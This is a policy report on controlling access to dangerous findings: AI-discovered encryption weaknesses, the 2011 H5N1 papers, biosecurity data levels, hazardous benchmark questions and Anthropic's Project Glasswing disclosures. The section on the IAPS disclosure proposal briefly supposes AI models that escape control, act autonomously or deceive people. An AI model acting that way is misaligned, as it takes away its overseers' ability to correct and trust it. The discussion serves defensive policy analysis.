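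The government asked the companies to pause this work, and accounts differ on whether they all did. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cited two unnamed people who said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic had been holding back since October, and both said Google's research had almost stopped in November. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. According to Grubbs's *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), the Financial Times reported on 4 December that the NSA wanted to confine further work to small teams cooperating with the agency. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the research. On 8 December the NSA said its work with the companies was meant to protect them from foreign spies, and denied wanting to slow technological progress.

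The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It attributed the news to AI companies and said the discoveries affected some systems in use. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed faster migration. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that it had received a briefing.

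Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. On 3 December its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness. The NCSC kept its timetable, which gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems.

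The public statements worked like a tearline, telling people what to do while a smaller group kept the details. But the message was confusing, partly because Anthropic had published unrelated papers on 30 November. They described a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum replacements. The attack would need an enormously powerful quantum computer, and the NSA did not abandon the affected standards. Still, within three days readers heard both that an AI company had found weaknesses in the new cryptography and that they should hurry to adopt it.

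### What outsiders could infer

The announcement revealed a good deal about the secret. The companies wrote that the weaknesses were mathematical and had always existed, so they were not programming errors that a software update could fix. They also wrote that the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematical principles, which suggested that the weaknesses were in the older public-key systems, RSA and elliptic curves. Prince had already told people to assume that anything using either was affected.

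Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, went further after reading the NSA's advisory. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his reasoning that the attack probably ran on ordinary computers, since nobody had mentioned progress in building quantum ones. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times then reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a common version of RSA. On 7 December the New York Times named elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern. The companies had still not identified the algorithm, but anyone looking for the weakness now had a good idea of where to start.

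The most useful clue for a rival was that the search had succeeded at two companies. Some experts had expected this. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) recounts the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's prediction that AI companies were almost certainly holding back major discoveries, some of which would break systems in use. But official confirmation is a much better reason to spend money on a search than a prediction is, and in 2026 the government and the companies announced that there was a secret. During the Second World War, a Soviet physicist had to infer American nuclear secrecy from missing journal articles.

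### How long the secret might last

A mathematical weakness stays secret only until someone else finds it. If the chance of rediscovery is a constant *p* each month, the chance of the secret lasting *n* months is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At an assumed 10% a month, the chance of it lasting six months is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 53%. Five rival groups, each with an independent 2% chance a month, would together produce almost the same monthly risk.

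| Chance of rediscovery each month | Secret survives 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 78% | 38% |
| 5% | 74% | 54% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 26% | 7% | Almost 0% |

These periods roughly match real deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, about six months after the announcement. Britain's 2030 deadline is about 48 months away. At a monthly risk of 10%, secrecy would probably protect the two companies until they had finished but would almost certainly fail before Britain's most important systems had all moved. The monthly risk would have to be about 1.4% for secrecy to have an even chance of lasting until Britain's deadline.

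The true rate is unknown, and it probably rises over time as models improve and more people search. If it started at 10% and rose by two percentage points each month, the chance of the secret lasting six months would be 38%, compared with 53% at a constant 10%. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. A state that found the weakness would also have good reason to keep quiet, so defenders might not know the secret had been lost.

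Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that the rate is high, but how high depends on details they withheld. If both found the same weakness within weeks of each other, a third discovery could come very soon. If they found different ones, each might be hard to rediscover, but there would probably be more to find. The joint statement does not make clear which happened. The discovery dates would help outsiders estimate the risk, but they would also help a rival judge how far behind it was.

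### The case for withholding the details

A bank's IT staff can replace the vulnerable encryption without knowing how the attack works. The method would mainly help attackers until the replacement is finished, which takes years. Software makers can often patch an ordinary flaw in weeks, but replacing an algorithm means changing every device and program that uses it. The NSA warned that organisations may never be able to secure some equipment they are buying now (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, according to Whitehouse.

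Withholding a method for breaking old encryption can remain useful even after everyone has switched to new encryption. The NSA says that adversaries are already recording encrypted messages to decrypt later. Switching doesn't protect those copies, so a published attack could expose years of old medical records or diplomatic cables. Unlike a patched software flaw, the attack stays useful to adversaries for as long as the old messages matter.

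The companies also had good reason to tell the government first, because the NSA has the expertise to judge an attack and the authority to advise the most sensitive networks. The NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies expected.

### The case against

The missing details made it hard for defenders to decide what to fix first. An organisation with thousands of systems would want to replace the weakest encryption before the rest, but the government and the companies did not say which encryption was weakest. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that they also did not say whether the discoveries broke an algorithm completely or only weakened its mathematical foundations. Without these details, people speculated, and some feared that banks had only days or weeks left. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve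 signatures, fell sharply. Within hours of the NSA's warning, the owners of four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year moved their coins to safer addresses.

By then, outsiders had largely worked out the family of algorithms, so there was little reason left to hide it. Naming it would have helped defenders set priorities and given attackers little they had not already read. Withholding the method is much easier to justify.

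Pausing the research is harder to justify than either. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing discovery, because other countries can do the same mathematics. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". A pause reduces what spies can steal from American companies, but it also gives foreign researchers time to catch up and stops American researchers from finding out whether the replacement algorithms have weaknesses of their own.

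The NSA was considering going further by requiring security clearances for sensitive AI-assisted cryptography and a first look at any significant finding, according to Geo News. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. The government's legal position looks weak, since the companies made the discoveries with their own models and cryptographic research counts as speech under *Bernstein*. In practice, the companies' consent may matter more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government was right to decide how such work happens and who sees it.

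A first look would also give the NSA an advantage that defenders may not want it to have. In 1982 the government wanted to restrict cryptography partly because publication might give foreign governments codes that the NSA could not easily break. An agency that reads foreign messages can benefit from a weakness for as long as foreigners leave it unfixed. But in December the NSA publicly urged a rapid move away from the weak systems, advice that foreign governments could also follow, which is evidence against the suspicion that it would exploit such weaknesses.

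The restrictions have already reached researchers outside the companies. According to Grubbs, a cryptographer who opposes them, Anthropic now forbids all customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. The company expects this to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus models, but concedes that it may block legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography. Very few of Claude's users are cryptographers, so even that share could include much of their work with it.

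## The bird flu papers and graded access to biological data

Defenders in biology, unlike a bank replacing weak encryption, often need the dangerous finding itself, because a vaccine maker or a laboratory tracking an outbreak has to know what changed in a virus and what the change does. These defenders work in many countries, and few hold security clearances. In 2011, two papers on bird flu led the US government to look for a way to share the full details with such people and no one else. It did not find one. Some researchers now propose a similar system for the data used to train biological AI models.

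### The two papers

H5N1 is a strain of influenza that spreads easily among birds but not among people. It often kills the few people who catch it. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread from person to person, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid several researchers to investigate. Ron Fouchier led a team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led another at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each team produced a modified virus that travelled through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as a model for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

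The NIH did not realise what its grants had produced until the teams submitted their manuscripts. The government then consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. The board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but remove the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. It considered the conclusions valuable as a warning to health officials that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but the methods would help other people make such a virus.

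This was only advice. The board had no legal authority over the articles, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out, and the health department had none over the journals. The department had once before tried and failed to talk a journal out of publishing a worrying paper. This time both journals agreed to wait.

### Why nobody could restrict the full text to those who needed it

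The board's plan also required a secure way to give the missing details to researchers and health officials with a legitimate need. The health department endorsed the idea and began working on it, but eventually rejected it as infeasible for these two papers.

The Congressional Research Service lists the questions that the department would have had to answer: who would define and store the restricted information, who would judge each applicant (including scientists who had not yet entered the field), and what the penalty would be for passing the details on. Researchers who built on the restricted results would also want to publish, and their papers might reveal what the originals had left out. Fouchier had already announced his first results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Nature*'s editors decided not to consider redacting papers or limiting them to selected readers in future,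 while *Science*'s editors supported an international access system.

Restricted access faced worse obstacles internationally. A WHO meeting in February 2012 discussed it and acknowledged that it would be hard to set up quickly, according to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012). Under a WHO agreement, countries share samples of influenza viruses and can expect to share the benefits of research on them. If the United States withheld results, countries with outbreaks might stop sending samples, and scientists would know less about how the virus was changing. The meeting favoured full publication.

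Ken Berns, a member of the American board, later said there was no good international way to forward the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on", according to *One Study, Two Paths*.

Classification, the government's normal way to restrict fundamental research under Directive 189, would have been worse still because it would have hidden the findings from health officials in the countries where H5N1 was circulating. A milder control, requiring a security review before publication, could have created legal problems. American export law exempts fundamental research, but not if the government requires such a review. The law also treats telling a foreign citizen about controlled research as an export, even inside the United States. A university that accepted a review of its flu papers might therefore have needed a licence before a foreign student could join the project. Some universities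 refuse grants that require these reviews.

### How the board reversed itself

The authors revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. It also received a classified briefing and unpublished data on how the virus was spreading in nature. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12–6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after further scientific revision.

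The majority concluded that the revised papers would not allow anyone to misuse the research in the near term, because neither modified virus seemed to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also thought the findings could improve surveillance and feared that redaction would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought the virus in Fouchier's manuscript appeared to combine the two properties and that the paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the benefits, since existing surveillance was too slow to catch a dangerous strain before it spread.

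The board did not say how much its decision was due to a lower estimate of the danger and how much to giving up on restricted access. Its report gives the lower danger as a reason, while Berns stressed the failure to make redaction work. The board repeated that there was a critical need for a way to share sensitive results with selected people, and the dissenters agreed. Both journals published the papers, *Nature* on 2 May.

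The split also suggests that setting protection by level of danger may be hard. Eighteen experts had the same manuscript and could question its authors, but they still disagreed about whether it was dangerous.

### The Dutch export licence

Dutch officials had more legal power than their American counterparts, but it came from rules against the spread of weapons. Many wanted to block Fouchier's paper but had no law designed for that purpose, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). European Union export rules cover applied life science research but exempt fundamental research. In March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament that sending the detailed findings outside the EU required a permit, as CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported.

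Fouchier at first planned to publish without an export licence. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that he could face up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines. He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April.

His employer, Erasmus, then sued to establish that scientists did not need export licences to publish. A district court ruled for the government in September 2013. In 2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling on procedural grounds, because Erasmus already had its licence and so had no reason to sue. It did not decide whether the work was fundamental research or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity expert, told Arms Control Law that scientists generally assumed the requirement still applied. He could not say how it would work for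 a Dutch journal that foreigners read online, and thought it would be slightly ridiculous to carry a licence to a conference.

Dutch officials could thus block the paper's publication but could not limit who read it once they allowed it. Van der Bruggen and colleagues at the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had suggested a permanent commission to advise scientists on security from the funding stage onwards. The government declined in October 2014 because it thought its own export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that neither office was independent.

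### American policy moves from the paper to the experiment

The NSABB had concluded that review should begin before a manuscript is finished. The day before its March 2012 meeting, the White House issued a policy on "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that others could directly misuse to do serious harm. Funding agencies had to check their projects for seven types of experiment on listed pathogens and toxins. For a project of concern, the agency and the researchers would agree on a plan to reduce the risk. If the plan was not enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop funding it.

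The NIH reviewed 785 projects and found ten of concern, seven of them on influenza. So the policy affected few researchers, but its reliance on a list made it easy to miss other research of concern. In 2001, scientists working on pest control unexpectedly produced a mousepox virus that defeated vaccination in mice, which raised fears about smallpox. The Congressional Research Service doubted that the new policy would have identified that kind of research.

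A 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions their own duties, and 2017 guidance covered potential pandemic pathogens. A 2024 policy covered both dual-use research and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Outsiders had trouble judging how well the reviews worked. GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended that the health department publish key information about its risk reviews, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

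In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for research that might be "dangerous gain-of-function", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The order also called for a new policy, which is dated 20 July 2026 and replaces the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 versions (United States Government, 2026). It uses a test based on outcomes instead of a list of pathogens. Agencies may not fund work on any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven results, such as greater transmissibility, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences".

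The lead researcher on each proposal must state in writing whether it meets the definition. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the researcher's institution helps assess the risks and benefits. A single government-wide board then has about 90 days to recommend whether an agency may fund the work. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

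The policy does much less about publication. A risk plan can require researchers to warn a journal before they submit a paper, and editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. The government has therefore put most of its effort into preventing dangerous results, which avoids having to decide who may read them. But this approach helps little with a result that surprises everyone, as the mousepox result did, beyond requiring researchers to stop and report it.

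Some supporters of stricter control dislike the wording of the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime supporter of tighter rules, thought the new ones could turn out too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Agencies had suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy's broad definitions would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

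Those suspensions last until the agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review system exists. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance, which ended in mid-November 2026, but another gives them 180 days, which runs to January 2027.

The policy largely exempts work done only on computers. A federally funded laboratory may develop or use an AI model to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concern. The restrictions apply once someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that a White House group will monitor AI in biology. In June, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had asked Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA, a control at a later step.

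### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Because computational work is exempt, the developers of biological AI models mostly decide what their models should learn. Some have left viral data out of training. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gathers the evidence on what this achieves.

ESM3 is a model that generates proteins. Its developers found that removing viral proteins from the training data noticeably reduced its performance on virus-related tests. The developers of Evo 2, a similar model for genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model then did poorly at predicting how changes to the genomes of human viruses would affect the viruses' fitness.

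Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then tested whether the gap would last. They trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, then tested it on other human viruses that it had not seen. It predicted their sequences better than the original model did, and it also better predicted which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Leaving data out therefore works only until someone adds them, and the developer of an open model cannot stop a user who has the missing data from doing so.

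Excluding data also removes useful abilities. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concluded that nobody can identify in advance which data points to exclude to prevent a risky prediction, such as increased virulence, while still allowing a related beneficial one, such as whether a viral vaccine is harmless. Developers can mostly only exclude large swaths of data. Researchers who study viruses for medicine lose the most, and they have no say in the decision.

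### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the most dangerous data before they reach developers. The Center for Health Security (2024) had earlier urged the US government to help prevent the release of highly sensitive biological data while keeping them available for legitimate research. Bloomfield's team turned that aim into five Biosecurity Data Levels, which rank data by what a model could learn from them.

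| Level | What the data could teach a model | Condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biology | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
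| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms | Screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and checkers would examine the results before release. Any model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay in that environment. OpenSAFELY already lets researchers analyse health records this way in England, though nobody has shown that the approach works for large AI training runs.

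This scheme is similar to the mechanism that the health department could not build in 2012, but it is more practical for two reasons. The rules would apply only to new data, so nobody would have to withdraw results that colleagues had already heard at a conference. The data can also stay on the secure computer, so the scheme relies less on punishing people who pass them on.

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. The lead researcher would classify the data before collecting them, and an institutional or regional committee would check the decision by a guaranteed deadline. The board itself would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Researchers could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover private companies, which the 2026 policy on pathogen research mostly does not, as well as government grantees. The rules would not apply during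 a serious outbreak, when fast sharing matters most.

These safeguards respond to complaints about how the NIH controls access to people's genetic data. Committees of NIH staff decide who may see the data. They can take months, and some scientists have found their decisions arbitrary and nearly impossible to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues also criticise earlier dual-use policies for requiring scientists to guess what someone could "reasonably" anticipate from an experiment. Their own definitions of the levels still use that wording, and the board would have to replace it with named virus families, data types and quantities. Because secure computing is expensive, Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform that small laboratories could use.

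More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on a narrow band of biological data, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). The higher levels have less experimental support than level 1. ESM3 and Evo 2 show the effect of viral sequences and proteins in general, which belong at level 1. The higher levels rest on the assumption that a model also needs laboratory measurements of what each change does to a virus. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If sequences are enough, the strictest controls would apply to measurements that models don't need, and much of the sequence data they use would already be public.

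A law that stopped private scientists from publishing their own measurements could amount to a prior restraint, as could proposals to make AI research secret. The authors suggest the NIH could start with its own grantees if Congress is slow to act. That would be easier to defend in court but would leave out the private laboratories they most want to add.

A related plan would restrict access to the finished models. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends that developers match access to the risk of each tool, and that funders provide free or cheap computing to those who follow the procedures. The developer would decide who gets access. The plan could cover a model trained on old public data, which the data levels would not, but only if the model's developer chose to take part.

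### Test questions that are themselves hazardous

Testers face a smaller version of the same problem when they decide who may see the questions they use to check whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon.

Test designers have tried two solutions. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of multiple-choice questions from 2024, excludes sensitive material. Anyone can check it, but a high score shows only that a model has knowledge related to the dangerous kind. The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 is closer to real work, with 322 questions about solving practical laboratory problems. Its designers published the scores but not the full set of questions. OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8% right, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

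Publishing the score while restricting the questions was sensible, but it means that the test's creators decide who may use it, and other scientists cannot easily find out whether some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers. These drawbacks matter more when AI companies use such scores to judge whether a model has reached one of their thresholds for biological risk.

A trusted research environment could let outside experts inspect the questions without copying them. Testing a model with the questions is harder, because the questions and the model usually belong to different organisations. If the testers send their questions to the company's computers, the company could keep the questions and train on them. If the company sends its model to the testers, it has to trust them with the weights.

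## Telling defenders first about software flaws found by AI

Software security researchers routinely give dangerous details only to the people who need them, which the US health department could not do in 2012. Their task is easier because usually only the company or volunteer that maintains a program can repair its flaws, and everyone knows who that is. In April 2026 Anthropic applied the same idea on a much larger scale with Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview.

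### Coordinated disclosure

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and both keep it secret for a limited time while the maker repairs it. The usual limit is 90 days from discovery, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026). If the maker produces a patch sooner, the finder publishes about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

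The deadline matters as much as the secrecy, because without one a software maker could leave a flaw unfixed indefinitely, and users would not know they were at risk.

A finder who cannot reach the maker, or whose flaw affects many makers, can ask a coordinator for help. In the United States this is often the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is separate from CAISI. CISA collects and analyses the report, works with the maker on a fix, gives users time to apply it and then publishes the flaw. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, CISA may publish after 45 days if the maker does not respond. Finders submit reports, anonymously if they wish, through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.

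Nobody in this process needs a security clearance, and the secrecy normally lasts months, compared with classification's default of 10 years. But the secrecy depends mostly on trust, because the main risk for someone who leaks a flaw report is losing access to future reports, whereas leaking a classified report can lead to prison.

When a warning has to go beyond the software's maker, security teams often label it using the Traffic Light Protocol. The sender chooses one of the protocol's labels, which are maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams.

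| Label | Who may receive the warning |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the sender gave it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, such as other banks' security teams, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

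The TLP labels show how widely a warning may be shared, not how dangerous the flaw is. A sender can therefore give the software's maker the details under TLP:RED and issue a separate notice under TLP:CLEAR telling everyone to update, much as an intelligence agency writes a tearline for wider release.

### From flaws to capabilities

In June 2024 Joe O'Brien and five colleagues at IAPS proposed extending this practice to dangerous AI capabilities, after interviewing 66 experts. Their plan has three roles:

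- Finders discover the capability. They can be the developer's own staff, testers under contract, independent researchers or government evaluators. Some reports would be mandatory and others voluntary.
- A coordinator, ideally an office that Congress creates within the government, receives the reports, judges which ones matter and passes them on. For serious cases it convenes a working group.
- Defenders act on the report. The coordinator chooses them according to the risk, from government agencies, AI companies and others such as cloud providers or firms that make synthetic DNA. If a model might escape control, the main defender is its own developer.

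In one hypothetical scenario, a company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA checks the finding and informs the National Security Council, while the company tightens its security. Government agencies then work with the company to use the model to find such flaws and get them repaired. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, the state's attacks achieve little.

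O'Brien and colleagues wanted to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learned of a capability. That time lasts only while hostile actors do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. It could end with a leak, the theft of the weights, a premature open release or another developer training an equivalent model, so defenders cannot know in advance how long they have. Open-weight models recently trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, which gives a rough idea.

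### Where the analogy fails

Installing a patch removes a software flaw, whereas training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or not releasing it, does not affect other companies' models. The cyber scenario works because defenders can turn one capability into a list of individual flaws, most of which the software's maker could patch. There is no such list in biology. If a model can help design a dangerous virus, an early report might start work on vaccines and better screening of DNA orders, but that work could take years and might never remove the danger. The encryption weaknesses of December 2026 fall in between, since a repair exists but takes years to install.

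It is also unclear who in government is responsible for many capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this gap for risks such as a model acting autonomously or deceiving people. Many of their interviewees thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, and O'Brien and colleagues feared this would lead some companies to report too much and others too little.

AI developers also face less pressure to act than software makers do. An outsider who finds a software flaw can threaten to publish it if the maker delays. The company that finds a new AI capability is often the one that built the model, and it may have no deadline except its own release date.

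Even a defender with clear responsibility may be too weak to act. The scenario relies on CISA, but by May 2026 the agency lacked "the bench strength" to take part in planning for AI, according to Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator quoted in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that in November CISA was absent from public discussions of the White House's new AI task force.

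### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's programme resembled the IAPS scenario, except that the company picked the defenders itself. Its launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* describes the participants as about 50 technology and finance companies, plus the Pentagon. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

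In the first month or so, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 projects, and the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. By 22 May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic tells maintainers about a flaw only after this kind of review, unless they ask for unchecked reports. Some maintainers asked the company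 to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough.

The company's public dashboard shows how the backlog grew. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Projects | Known patches | Share patched | No known patch |
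|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 281 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 680 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The number of flaws without a patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled. By November, more than 160 days had passed since Anthropic reported the first 1,596 flaws. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, 967 would still have had no known patch. The true number may be lower, because Anthropic has withdrawn some reports and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic's policy is to publish a flaw's details once its disclosure window closes. Such a deadline puts useful pressure on a careless company, but it is much harder to justify for a volunteer who has received dozens of reports at once.

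Outsiders could not easily check the early claims. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. The 90-day disclosure convention justified much of that secrecy in May, but less of it by September, when Anthropic updated its public ledger of flaws. Garrity (2026) examined the ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. By then, Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings, fewer than 10% of which had reached a maintainer. The dashboard showed 421 patches, but the ledger listed only 202 fixed flaws. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

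Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Other people can evidently find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait for review, and some of those people may be attackers.

The results suggest that early access works best for organisations that own their code and pay people to repair it. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them.

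### The dispute over non-disclosure agreements

For almost six weeks, participants could not freely share what they had found. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic that participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement preventing them from warning others about critical flaws. His letter, reproduced in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), gave the example of a large hospital that could not tell smaller ones about a flaw in software they all used. He urged OpenAI to make sure its own access programme had no such restriction.

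Anthropic changed the terms on 18 May, as Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported. A spokesperson said Glasswing had never had a specific non-disclosure agreement. The partners had asked for confidentiality, and Anthropic had written it into their contracts. According to Techzine, the partners feared becoming targets if their findings spread. They may now share their findings with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, if they follow responsible disclosure standards.

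Both accounts describe a restriction in the contracts, but they differ over who wanted it. The partners' fear was reasonable for flaws in their own private code, which few others need to know about, but it was a poor reason to restrict warnings about shared software. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, a bank could have marked information about a flaw in its own payment system TLP:RED and circulated a warning about a common program at TLP:GREEN.

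### Who is left out

For Glasswing, Anthropic chose partners whose software many others depend on. This is a sensible way to protect the most people with few partners, because a repair to a popular browser also reaches a rural hospital that isn't a partner. But the hospital still has to install the update, and it may also depend on specialised equipment whose maker was not invited. Attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Organisations that update slowly are therefore in more danger once a flaw becomes public, and they are often the small ones that no company picks as a partner.

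Warning more organisations about a flaw increases the chance of a leak. Suppose each recipient has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking the warning within 90 days. The chance of at least one leak is then 22% with 50 recipients and 63% with 200. This is a good reason to limit who receives the details of an unpatched flaw, but it does not apply to advice about installing updates or to tools that help small organisations check their own systems.

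Executive Order 14409, issued in June, directed CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools. Where appropriate, these include "covered frontier models", which are models whose cyber skills pass a classified threshold. But a small utility also needs staff who can use such a model and act on its findings.

### The federal clearinghouse

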